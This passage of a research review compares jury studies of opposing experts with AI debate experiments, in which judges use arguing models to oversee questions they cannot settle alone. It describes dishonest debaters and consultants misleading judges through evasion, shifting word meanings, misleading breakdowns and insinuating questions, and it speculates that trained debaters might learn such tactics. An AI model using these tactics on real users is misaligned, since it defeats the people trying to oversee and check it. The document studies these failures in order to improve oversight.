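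### Sensitisation and general scepticism

An opposing expert can make jurors better at telling good expert evidence from bad (sensitisation) or make them less likely to believe any expert evidence (general scepticism). To tell these effects apart, an experimenter has to vary both whether the first expert's study is sound and whether an opposing expert appears. The table gives invented figures for the share of jurors who believe the first expert.

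| First expert's study | No opponent | Opponent present, if jurors become sensitised | Opponent present, if jurors become sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 70% | 70% | 45% |
| Flawed | 65% | 30% | 40% |

In an experiment that used only flawed studies, the opponent would appear to succeed in both cases, because belief in the bad evidence falls. The difference appears when the study is sound. Suppose half of all experts present sound studies, and jurors are right to believe those and disbelieve the rest. Jurors are then right 52.5% of the time without an opponent and 70% if the opponent sensitises them. If the opponent only makes them sceptical, they are still right 52.5% of the time, because they believe fewer good experts as well as fewer bad ones.

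Scepticism does help if most of the evidence is bad. If only one expert in five had a sound study, jurors made sceptical by an opposing expert would be right 57% of the time, against 42% without one. *Considering Forensic Science* (Scobie, 2018) examines such a case, the identification of suspects by measuring faces in images. The validity of the whole field is in doubt, so Scobie argues that researchers should first test whether an opposing expert makes jurors more sceptical of it. Jurors seem to trust forensic identification a great deal, since Scobie cites a finding that they put the risk of a false match below one in a million for five techniques.

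### Opposing experts in mock trials

The psychologists Lora Levett and Margaret Kovera published an experiment of this kind in 2008. Members of the public read a transcript of a child sexual abuse trial in which a defence expert described a study. In some versions the study was sound, while in others it lacked a control group or had a confound. Some participants also read testimony from a prosecution expert, who either criticised the study's method or did not discuss it.

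Participants gave more guilty verdicts when the prosecution had an expert, whether or not the defence expert's study was sound and whether or not the prosecution expert criticised its method. Levett and Kovera concluded that the opposing expert had made jurors sceptical of expert testimony in general. There was a slight hint of sensitisation in participants' ratings of the study. Only those who had heard an opposing expert criticise the method rated the sound study above the one without a control group, and the difference was marginally significant.

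Austin describes a second experiment by Levett and Kovera, from 2009, with stronger signs of sensitisation. In a sexual harassment trial, the plaintiff's expert presented a study that either had or lacked a control group. Participants who heard an opposing expert criticise the method rated the study as more valid, and the plaintiff's expert as more competent, when the study had a control group. But these ratings had no effect on their verdicts. The mere presence of an opposing expert again lowered participants' opinion of the plaintiff's expert.

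Kovera, in *Expert Evidence*, attributes the scepticism to two inferences jurors make when experts disagree: that the experts are "hired guns" who say what their side pays them to say, and that scientists have reached no consensus on the question. Such disagreement can harm the reputation of a whole field. Austin cites a 2004 experiment by Devenport and Cutler in which an opposing expert lowered both jurors' ratings of psychology as a science and the credibility of the psychologist who testified first.

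An opposing expert can even reverse what jurors have correctly learned. In a 1995 experiment by Cutler and Penrod, a single expert on eyewitness memory made jurors more sensitive to how well the witness had been able to see the crime. When a second expert criticised the research behind this testimony, jurors became less sensitive to these conditions and more sceptical of the witness. Even unopposed experts on eyewitness memory have usually made jurors more sceptical of eyewitnesses. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* cites a review of 12 studies from before 1995, 10 of which found this effect. Only two of the eight studies that could also test for sensitisation found it.

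According to the Association for Psychological Science article, Jones and Kovera found in 2015 that an opposing expert did sensitise jurors when a visual demonstration showed them the flaws and why each one undermined the conclusion. In her doctoral research, *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, Levett (2005) tried to correct for jurors' attitudes and for the way experts present their credentials, but concluded that these changes needed more testing.

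Opposing experts have also reduced the impact of forensic evidence. Hans describes a 2021 study by Mitchell and Garrett in which a defence expert could neutralise the prosecution's fingerprint evidence by testifying that the print was too poor to judge, or that it ruled out the defendant. Testimony about the method's error rates was less effective. In a 2024 study, a defence expert who explained the limits of firearms examination also reduced the impact of the prosecution's expert. Sensitisation and scepticism would both weaken the prosecution's evidence, so these results do not show which was responsible. But the fingerprint study suggests that jurors respond more to a claim about the specific evidence than to a general criticism of the method. A dishonest debater could also benefit from this by asserting that clause 19 does not apply to this cellar.

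### When cross-examination exposes a flaw

Cross-examination can fail because the lawyer does not ask about the flaw, or because jurors do not see why the answer matters. Austin tested both possibilities. She gave 95 lawyers a summary of a trial in which an expert relied on an intelligence test. In some versions the test gave inconsistent scores, and in some the experimenter's expectations might have biased the research. The lawyers rated the inconsistent test as poorer science, but did not write questions that would have exposed the problem. They did not rate the possibly biased research lower, although some wrote questions about the bias.

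The Association for Psychological Science article describes an earlier study of lawyers with a similar result. Lawyers challenged the design of a good study as often as that of a flawed one, and 95% said they would ask the trial judge to exclude the testimony. Such lawyers would probably encourage jurors to doubt good and bad science alike, because they would raise much the same objections to both.

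In Austin's second experiment, mock jurors watched a video of a trial in which the questions did address the flaws. This did not help them judge whether the test was consistent or whether the research was valid.

Austin and Kovera had more success with a long cross-examination about a missing control group. Students who heard it rated a study with a control group as more valid than one without. Those who heard the lawyer attack only the expert's credentials rated both studies highly. According to the Association for Psychological Science article, cross-examination has not helped jurors recognise an unreliable psychological test or a study that failed to measure what it claimed to. Austin suggests that a missing control group is easier to understand. Cross-examination may therefore work best on flaws that jurors are already close to recognising.

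Hostile questions can also damage the credibility of an expert who has done nothing wrong. Austin describes a 1990 experiment by Kassin, Williams and Saunders in which a lawyer attacked a psychologist's credibility with a question. Participants then found the psychologist less credible, even if the psychologist denied the accusation or the lawyer withdrew the question after an objection. The same tactic did not reduce the credibility of the alleged victim. Austin suggests that jurors felt more able to judge the victim's testimony for themselves, and so relied less on cues like the lawyer's question.

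### Juries that choose between a strong and a weak expert

*Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) tested a situation closer to debate, in which two experts disagree and one has much better evidence. In a mock trial, a worker blamed his colon cancer on PCBs, the industrial chemicals in Cooper and colleagues' experiment. One expert presented a rat study that found a link between PCBs and cancer, and the other presented one that found no link. The strong study had a control group, gave the rats realistic doses and had passed peer review. The weak study had none of these. The experts had similar credentials and pay, and the researchers varied which side had the strong study.

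The participants were 192 students in 32 juries of six. According to a questionnaire, half of each jury enjoyed demanding thought and half did not. All the juries heard lawyers question both experts about their credentials, their pay and how often they testified for the same side. Half the juries also heard a lawyer expose the flaws in the weak study. Participants rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6 before and after discussing the case.

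| Cross-examination of the weak expert | Strong expert's credibility, before → after discussion | Weak expert's credibility, before → after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials and pay only | 4.64 → 4.76 | 4.88 → 4.36 |
| Credentials, pay and flaws in the study | 4.52 → 5.07 | 4.45 → 3.52 |

Before the discussion, even jurors who had heard about the flaws rated the two experts almost equally. Afterwards they rated the strong expert 1.55 points higher, compared with 0.40 among jurors who had heard only about credentials and pay. This looks like sensitisation, because the strong expert gained credibility while the weak one lost it. The cross-examination apparently gave jurors facts whose importance they saw only in discussion.

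The results for verdicts are less clear. Salerno and colleagues combined each person's verdict and confidence into a score from 1 to 22, where 22 meant complete confidence in the verdict that matched the strong study. Jurors who had heard about the flaws scored higher. The average score rose by about the same amount with discussion whether jurors had heard about the flaws (from 16.3 to 17.5) or not (from 15.3 to 16.5). The researchers nevertheless concluded that discussion improved verdicts only for jurors who had heard about the flaws. They also concluded that, among jurors who had not, discussion made people who dislike demanding thought slightly less accurate, but this decline was only marginally significant.

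Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that matched the strong study. About a fifth ran out of time, so nearly as many must have agreed on the wrong verdict as on the right one. That result is hard to reconcile with the individual scores, which clearly favoured the strong expert on average.

Salerno and colleagues also analysed what jurors said about the experts. About 80% of these comments concerned the content of the testimony, and 14% concerned matters such as credentials, pay and manner. Credentials and pay contained no information about who was right, yet juries that made proportionally more comments in the second group were more likely to reach the right verdict, though the overall relationship was barely significant. These comments seemed to make jurors who already favoured the strong expert more persuasive to the others, but did not help jurors who favoured the weak expert.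 A sample of 32 juries is too small to assume that this pattern holds generally.

Real jurors also concentrate on content. Hans describes a study of fifty civil trials in Arizona, where jurors may question witnesses. Only 5.8% of their 257 questions to experts were about credentials or experience, while a third were about causes. Recordings of the juries' discussions showed that jurors with a better understanding of the evidence helped the others and tended to have the most influence. A single judge in a debate has no such help, though developers could use panels of judges.

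### Reforms that courts have tried

Hans and her colleagues tested several aids on mock jurors who watched a one-hour trial in which two experts disagreed about DNA evidence. Jurors understood the evidence better if they had a notebook containing the experts' slides and a glossary, or a checklist to guide their decision. Taking notes and asking the experts questions did not help, although both have helped in other studies. The trial may have been too short for notes to matter. Discussion also improved understanding, especially among jurors with less formal education.

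A tutorial before the experts testify can teach jurors some of the knowledge they lack. In a small study that Hans describes, a video about the patent system greatly increased people's knowledge. But it explained the general process rather than the science in a particular case, and some patent lawyers complained that it favoured the patent office's point of view. A tutorial for debate judges could also favour one side, because its author chooses which principles to teach.

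The trial judge's instructions, the third safeguard in *Daubert*, seem to help jurors less. Austin cites a survey in which fewer than a third of jurors in criminal cases knew which side had to prove its case. Researchers have made instructions easier to understand by using shorter sentences and common words. However, jurors can't learn how to recognise a bad study from an instruction on the burden of proof, which covers only how certain they must be.

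A court can also appoint a neutral expert. In a 1991 experiment by Brekke and colleagues, jurors remembered less of the testimony and found the trial less interesting when a judge questioned a court-appointed expert than when lawyers questioned one the prosecution had hired. Perhaps people pay less attention to an expert they assume is impartial, but the experiment changed both who hired the expert and who asked the questions, so the questioning could also explain the result. Austin and Kovera later found that court appointment affected neither the verdict nor how well jurors judged the science, but only 71% of their participants had noticed who hired the expert, so this was a weak test.

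Some courts in Australia and Canada have experts testify together, a practice lawyers call "hot tubbing". Kovera explains that the experts first write a joint report on where they agree and disagree. At the trial they discuss only the disagreements, question each other and then take questions from the trial judge and the lawyers. This is the court procedure most like debate, but one of the least tested. Kovera's laboratory collected data on whether it improves jurors' decisions, but her account doesn't include the results. A simpler reform would be to have opposing experts testify one straight after the other, because they may otherwise appear days or weeks apart, which makes their claims hard to compare.

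### How far the comparison with AI debate holds

Nobody pays an AI debater, and both debaters can be copies of the same model, so the judge has no reason to regard one as a hired gun. But the judge knows that one debater is defending a wrong answer, which could make them suspicious of both. The other reason for jurors' scepticism is that they take disagreement as a sign that the field lacks consensus. This inference should matter less in experiments where the judge knows that one answer is correct, but it could matter more when people use debate on open scientific questions. Mock trials have not tested either change.

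Scepticism would also have different consequences in AI debate than in court. In Levett and Kovera's first experiment, it favoured the prosecution because the defence lost the benefit of its expert. A debate judge has to choose an answer, so a judge who doubts both sides equally can only guess or rely on prior beliefs.

Lawyers sometimes fail to ask about a flaw, whereas AI debaters can question each other and may understand the subject much better than a lawyer. This should help when the judge lacks only a fact. Hans describes an asbestos trial in which the plaintiffs' expert said that the lung disease asbestosis gets progressively worse. The defence called nobody to explain that its course varies, so the jury compensated every plaintiff as if they would all become as ill as the worst affected. A debater as skilled as its opponent would have had the knowledge and the incentive to correct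 the expert's claim. However, better questioning does not ensure that the judge will understand the answer. Austin's mock jurors heard questions that addressed the flaws and still did not judge the science better.

Courts exclude some unreliable evidence before jurors hear it. Developers can instead require debaters to quote their sources and check each quotation automatically. This should stop a debater from inventing a passage, but not from misinterpreting a real one. Accurate quotations also would not have helped McAuliff and Duckworth's mock jurors, most of whom knew about the interviewer's expectations but did not seem to see why they mattered.

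Experts in most mock trials follow a script, so they cannot try another explanation when jurors miss the point. Debate could help because a debater can keep returning to one flaw and, if the judge may ask questions, respond to the judge's confusion. Jones and Kovera's result suggests that explaining step by step why a flaw matters can work when ordinary opposing testimony does not.

Training AI debaters on verdicts makes their behaviour harder to predict. Either debater could learn to ask the kind of insinuating question that damaged the psychologist in Kassin and colleagues' experiment, even when the accusation was false. If such questions work better against a debater who admits uncertainty, they will favour the dishonest side. Mock trials cannot settle this, because their experts and lawyers have not practised on thousands of verdicts.

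## Debate experiments in which the judge lacks a text

Debate experiments can show how often judges reach the right answer, which most mock trials cannot. Several of the best-known experiments used questions about short stories. Debate did not help people in the 2022 experiments, but it did in those from 2023 and 2024.

### Hiding the story and checking the quotations

In the hidden-passage design, the debaters can read a story that the judge cannot. The judge sees a question, two possible answers and what the debaters write, including short quotations. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael explained that repeatable tests with real experts and non-experts are hard to devise, so someone who has read the story stands in for the expert.

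The questions come from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions on texts of about 5,000 words, most of them science fiction. For the later experiments, researchers chose questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one that readers had found tempting. General knowledge helps little because the stories are fiction. In the 2023 experiment, judges began 91% of debates with 45% to 55% confidence in each answer.

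Judges also need to know whether a quotation is real. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a program that compares each quotation with the story, ignoring capital letters and punctuation. The judge sees exact matches in green and the other quotations in yellow, and is told to trust only the green ones. Khan and colleagues point out that without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to find out. A genuine quotation can still mislead, since it may be a character's lie or the next page may contradict it, and only the opponent can tell the judge so.

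### Two experiments that found no benefit

The 2022 experiments limited the judge's time with the story instead of hiding it. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to argue for one of two answers in up to 500 characters, supported by one to three extracts. The published collection has 2,944 arguments, half of them for correct answers. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds per question. Some saw only the story, some also saw the extracts chosen by both sides, and some saw the arguments as well.

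The extracts helped judges, but adding arguments did not. On about half of the questions, both hurried and careful readers had found the wrong answer tempting. Judges got 68.0% of these right with the story alone, 73.3% with the extracts and 71.7% with extracts and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions. Of 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, in some cases after finding them misleading.

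One possible reason was that neither writer had answered the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore had professional writers add a counter-argument to each argument. They kept the better half of 32 trial judges. These 16 people had five minutes per judgement, still had access to the story, and could abstain. After reading the counter-arguments, judges were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. Judges who saw only the story and extracts were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. When the payments were changed to make abstaining the better choice unless a judge was at least 75% sure, judges were right 64.7% of the time with arguments and 66.7% without. None of these differences was significant.

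The arguments did not improve judges' confidence either. Under the original payments, judges who read them were more often confidently wrong and less often confidently right. Poor writing does not obviously explain this, since members of the research team rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average. Most counter-arguments were also direct replies to the arguments they were meant to answer.

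### Skilled human debaters

Michael and colleagues did not give judges the story at all. Their 19 participants served as both debaters and judges, and 12 of them belonged to New York University's debate team. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including 250 of quotation, and consultants had twice as much. Judges had unlimited time, could ask questions, and decided when to stop.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that is only just statistically significant. The researchers introduced consultancy partway through the project, after some participants had changed, but the result held after adjusting for who was judging. Consultants with the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies. They revealed only 3.5% of the story, so judges were not reading the whole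 text in instalments, as they could in a debate of unlimited length.

Accuracy counts a hesitant mistake and a confident one alike, so the researchers also scored judges on the probability *p* that they gave to the correct answer:

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued).

A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. A judge who is 90% sure scores about −0.15 if right and −3.3 if wrong, before any deduction for extra rounds. Judges averaged −0.89 in debate and −1.24 in consultancy. Consultancy judges chose the right answer three times out of four, but they would have scored better on average by saying 50% at the start. Their confident mistakes lost them more than their correct answers gained, and the deductions for length are too small to explain the low average.

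Debate judges were better calibrated than consultancy judges. The average gap between their confidence and their accuracy was 11 percentage points in debate and 17 in consultancy. But even debate judges were right only 88% of the time when they were at least 95% confident.

The researchers then read every session that ended in a wrong verdict, about 25 for each method. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater did not present important evidence when it was needed. Judges also contributed by missing a clear argument (38%) or by stopping after one round or immediately after changing their minds (33%). A session could have several faults.

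The curse of knowledge may explain some of the honest debaters' mistakes. In early trials without questions from the judge, debates continued until both debaters agreed to stop. These debates often ended too soon because the honest debater overestimated the strength of their own case, and Michael and colleagues suggest that the curse of knowledge may have caused this. In the main experiment, however, the researchers did not distinguish debaters who thought they had shown enough from those who had overlooked a better passage.

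The same judges also evaluated GPT-4, which was a weak debater and a poor liar. They were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies, so debate had no advantage. About a third of the text that GPT-4 quoted in debates had already appeared in the same debate, compared with 3% for human debaters. When GPT-4 was a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended a wrong answer and 74% of the time if it defended a correct one.

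### More persuasive AI debaters

Khan and colleagues got AI debaters to perform much better. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a copy of the model that had not seen the story picked the most convincing one. Debates lasted three rounds, and transcripts in both methods were limited to 900 words. The 21 human judges had four weeks to answer 47 questions and gave 953 verdicts in all.

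Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. On a separate set of 24 questions, people who saw no transcript scored 60%, so the wording of the questions and answers contained some clues. Judges of debates tended to be underconfident. In debates where the judge asked no questions, 65% of the questions remained after verdicts given with less than 75% confidence were discarded, and 94% of the remaining verdicts were right. Combining several people's verdicts on a question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%. However, each judge had read a different debate on that question, so combining verdicts may have offset the debaters' mistakes as well as the judges'.

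The 161 wrong verdicts followed much the same pattern as those in 2023. In 67% of the failed debates, the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence from the consultant. Asking for contrary evidence often did not help, because an honest consultant who has none gives the same reply as a dishonest one who is hiding it.

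Khan and colleagues also tested whether more persuasive debaters make verdicts less accurate. They rated 20 versions of several models by how often each won in a tournament with AI judges. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, because they improved more when defending correct answers than wrong ones. They also used more genuine quotations, and a story usually contains better evidence for the right answer. In consultancy, greater persuasiveness made verdicts less accurate. Michael cautions that the AI judge in that test sided with the consultant about 90% of the time, so part of the decline may be due to that judge's tendency to agree.

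The evidence from people is thinner. Human judges were less accurate with two weaker models as debaters, which fits the trend. But they were about equally accurate with each of the two, although one had a far higher persuasiveness rating from the tournament. People and AI judges evidently differ in what persuades them.

### Why the results changed

The table shows accuracy with debate beside each experiment's main comparison. The one-turn figures cover the half of the questions described above, and the two-turn figures are for the original payments.

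| Experiment | Judge's access to the story | Compared with | Accuracy in comparison | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One turn, 2022 | 90 seconds | Extracts from both sides | 73% | 72% |
| Two turns, 2022 | 5 minutes | Extracts from both sides | 75% | 72% |
| Human debaters, 2023 | Quotations only | Consultancy | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Quotations only | Consultancy | 80% | 78% |
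| GPT-4 Turbo, 2024 | Quotations only | Consultancy | 78% | 88% |

Michael and colleagues suspected that debate worked in 2023 because the debates could continue for longer, the judge could ask questions, and the judge depended more on the debaters. Later experiments tested some of these explanations, and length seems to matter little. Khan and colleagues tried arguments of about 100 words and of more than 300, among other variations, and human judges of GPT-4 debates were right 86% to 92% of the time in all of them. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a follow-up with AI judges, found no difference between one turn and two. But neither experiment tested Michael and colleagues' reasoning, which was that debaters lie less when the opponent may always get another reply.

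Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. The researchers were surprised, since a question can direct the debaters to whatever the judge is unsure about. Michael and colleagues had found that judges who could not ask questions sometimes stayed confused about basic points, but had not measured the effect on accuracy. Questions may matter more with human debaters.

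There is better evidence that the debaters' skill matters. Greater skill probably explains why AI debate succeeded in 2024 after failing in 2023, since accuracy rose by ten points in debate and hardly changed in consultancy. However, the judges and questions were also different. Skill is a less convincing explanation for the 2022 failures, because the researchers rated the arguments highly.

Quotation checks cannot explain any of the change. Writers in 2022 selected extracts by highlighting the story, so every extract was genuine, and judges could click on it to see the surrounding text. The checks are still important when the story is hidden. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, AI judges did worse when debaters could argue but not quote.

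The comparison also changed, which may be the most important difference. In 2022, judges without arguments still saw extracts chosen by both sides, so the experiments tested whether arguments add anything to the evidence. In 2023 and 2024, debate was compared with a single consultant, who could leave out the evidence for the other answer. Judges could do better with debate just because it gave them the missing quotation, even if the arguments around it were useless.

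No experiment has separated these effects in people who cannot see the story. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges were more accurate when they saw only the quotations from both sides than when they also saw the arguments, similar to the 2022 result. Of 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

### What a quotation can settle

One of Michael and colleagues' debates shows how a quotation can sway a judge. In the story *The Cool War*, a Russian spy named Pashkov sells small arms to two Cubans. The judge had to decide whether Pashkov wanted them to make trouble for the Americans or to take the blame for his own scheme. The debater defending the first answer, which was wrong, quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that he favours "any disturbance close to the United States". The judge gave that answer a probability of 70%.

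The opponent then quoted a later passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, stolen from the Cubans, in a stolen car. Another passage reported that the car and invoice had been found, and the opponent had already quoted the Cubans' complaint that a Russian had framed them. The judge needed no special knowledge to understand this evidence once it was shown, and ended 99% sure of the correct answer. In a consultancy on the same question, the consultant argued for the wrong answer and the judge accepted it.

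In an invented physics debate, the question is which way a helium balloon on a string tied to the floor of a closed car leans when the car speeds up. The correct answer is forwards. The debater arguing for backwards quotes a textbook's statement that a body at rest stays at rest unless a force acts on it, and adds that this is why passengers sink into their seats. The opponent quotes the same textbook on how a fluid pushes an immersed body towards lower pressure. Both quotations are genuine and state true laws.

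The opponent can explain that the air in the car also lags behind, which raises the pressure at the back and pushes the balloon forwards. The first debater can truthfully reply that the balloon has inertia too. To see why this reply fails, the judge has to realise that the helium is lighter than the air it displaces, and so needs less force to keep up with the car. More passages from the textbook may not help a judge who cannot tell which law matters here.

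The hidden-passage experiments therefore test whether debate can close an information gap, and provide little evidence about an expertise gap. Their designers acknowledge much of this. Michael and colleagues describe the gap in their experiment as a "limited notion of expertise gap", and Khan and colleagues note that their debaters differed from the judges only in access to information. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which used the design with AI judges, defends it on the grounds that judges without the text have to rely on the quality of the arguments. But these judges can also rely on the quotations, as most of the people in the survey did.

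The benefit of debate can disappear when the judge has the same information as the debaters. Khan and colleagues found no improvement in this case when GPT-4 debated before a weaker AI judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise reports that, without hidden information, debate was not significantly better than asking a weak AI judge directly. Evidence on whether human judges do better has to come from experiments on unfamiliar science and other technical subjects.

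Some story questions require more than finding the right sentence. A character's motive, for example, may emerge only from many small details, none of which proves it. In 26% of the failed debates in Khan and colleagues' 2024 study, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. They do not report how often judges succeeded on such questions, so it is unclear whether these were unusually difficult. Even on these questions, judges could draw on ordinary experience of how people behave, which does not help with the balloon.

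## Debate experiments in which the judge lacks expertise

A team at OpenAI held debates about physics in the second half of 2019, before any of the experiments with short stories. Later researchers chose medicine, law, the constructed language Lojban and new technology. Judges in these experiments could read the whole question but still struggled to answer it. Debate often helped them, but they were right less often than judges in the best story experiments.

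### Physics puzzles

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates in which both debaters understood a physics puzzle and the judge did not. One debater honestly defended the correct answer and the other defended a worse one. The puzzles came from the book *Thinking Physics* and required careful thought but little calculation. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same amount. The team had also tried questions about a hidden text, but preferred physics because the judge has to use unfamiliar and confusing concepts.

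The first debates had few rules. Debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters, and online workers judged the transcripts, often in a hurry. The team then found better judges and let them question the debaters, but even intelligent, motivated people who spent about an hour on a debate judged unreliably.

One reason was that the dishonest debater would evade questions, either by ignoring them or by pretending not to understand and asking another, until the judge lost track of which objections still needed an answer. Dishonest debaters also broke the problem down in misleading ways, so that each of their claims was true but together they led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they only attacked such a breakdown than when they offered their own.

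The team therefore added structure to the debates. In each round, both debaters simultaneously presented an argument of two to four claims, then wrote objections to the other's argument. A debater could concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the final round won the debate. By then the disagreement was supposed to be narrow enough for the judge to settle. The team also told judges to assume that one debater never lied, so that the judges could look for evidence of a lie instead of weighing two long arguments.

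Narrower disagreements exposed a problem with ambiguous words. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, and water spills out of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but no water spills because the ice takes up space that the air used to occupy. If it means the ice and air together, an increase in displacement would spill water, but the displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater switched to whichever meaning suited the latest objection, and the honest debater could not reliably explain the switch in 250 characters.

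To prevent this, the team introduced cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, before the copy knows which step will come under attack. The honest debater can ask the copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air, then attack the step that fails under the meaning it gives. If the opponent later uses the other meaning, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. In the mathematical version of debate, cross-examination extends the problems a judge can settle from PSPACE to the class NEXP, which is probably larger. Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team suggested having a partner outside the room answer from the debater's earlier notes. They had not tested this.

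Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination helped in several practical examples. However, they had given up statistical comparisons to try new rules faster, so their account shows how debates fail but not how often. They wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes, but they were still finding failures easily. They also did not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, which are so long or confusing that neither debater can find the error.

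### Disputed claims about COVID-19 and climate change

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people have strong opinions, COVID-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims about it were true, such as the claim that home-made cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical masks. They took their 121 claims from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles.

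GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants. Each session had three rounds, and judges could ask questions. The table shows the share of correct judgements before and after 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges' view of COVID-19 | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after | Debate's final advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
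| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points (not significant) |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10 points |

Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. Its advantage over consultancy was larger among people with mainstream views because consultancy made them less accurate. They abandoned a correct initial answer about 60% of the time when a consultant argued against it. But debate's advantage did not differ significantly between the groups in an analysis that allowed for repeated judgements by the same person.

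The final conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgements of claims about climate change, and reports that debate's advantage was 4 to 10 points across COVID-19 and climate claims. The advantage on COVID-19 claims was 10 points, so the advantage on climate claims was presumably about 4.

Debate judges also had a better sense than consultancy judges of how reliable their answers were. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a judge assigns to an answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Debate judges scored 0.231 and consultancy judges 0.335. Consultancy judges would therefore have scored better by always answering 50%, as in the 2023 consultancies about short stories.

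Part of debate's advantage may again come from missing information. The researchers gave the AI systems relevant sources to cite, and a consultant could cite them selectively. When two AI models classified the arguments, the most common type was conflicting evidence, which appeared in 67% of debates and 43% to 56% of consultancies.

### Advisers that are usually right

Rahman and colleagues' consultants defended the wrong answer about half the time. Recchia and colleagues instead told people, truthfully, that the AI was correct most of the time. In their preliminary experiment, 192 participants each answered four questions, and the model's own answer was wrong on one of them. Half of the participants only chatted with the model, and they were right less often than the model alone. The other half first read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer, much like a single-turn debate, and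 then chatted with the model.

People who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who only chatted. The two groups' improvements did not differ significantly, and neither group beat the model. But when the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were right significantly more often. This last result needs to be replicated, because it comes from an exploratory analysis in which each person answered one question that the model got wrong.

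The arguments may have helped by making people more sceptical of the model. After the chat, the odds people gave to the model's answer had grown roughly threefold when they had read both arguments and about fivefold when they had not. A direct test found no significant effect of the arguments on people's ability to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. This pattern resembles the general scepticism that opposing experts produce in jurors, although the arguments did not noticeably reduce accuracy when the model was right.

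People corrected the model in 72 of the 192 cases where its original answer was wrong. In 20 of those, the model supported the right answer during the chat, so people had no error to catch there. In another 40, people got the model to contradict itself, or worked out the answer from its answers to different questions. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that lies competently or is consistently mistaken.

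The main experiment let people check the model's answers online. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they stated their confidence in every possible answer, read GPT-4's answer, researched the question and gave a final judgement. Half also received AI-written questions to guide their research, but they were right no more often than the others. Experts thought only about 40% of the guiding questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

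Doing research made participants more confident in the model's answer on average, even when it was wrong. This was true even of those who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants may have become more confident whenever any of the model's claims turned out to be true. In the flooded cellar case, someone could confirm that clause 4 covers water damage and feel surer that the insurer must pay, without looking for an exclusion.

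Some increase in confidence is reasonable after finding support, but it should not be the average result for wrong answers. Suppose a person is 70% confident in the model's answer, and that a check supports 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. By Bayes' theorem, confidence should rise to about 76% if the check supports the answer and fall to about 54% if it doesn't. Across wrong answers, average confidence should therefore be

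0.6 × 76% + 0.4 × 54% ≈ 67%,

which is lower than before the check. The same holds for any starting confidence and any informative check. An average rise therefore means that people gave too much weight to supporting evidence or too little to its absence.

Participants had difficulty even though it was possible to find the answers. Ten other people who researched the questions online without seeing the model's answers were right 73% of the time, about as often as those who saw them. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while another two scored 50% and 58%. A group of ten is too small to show that people do better without AI, but these scores suggest that research skill varies a great deal among non-experts.

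Recchia and colleagues tested only simple methods and say their results reveal little about how promising scalable oversight is in general. They also knew of no published experiment with human judges and a modern frontier model in which any oversight method beat open consultancy. Rahman and colleagues assigned the consultant's side at random, so their experiments did not include open consultancy.

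### Unfamiliar science and technology

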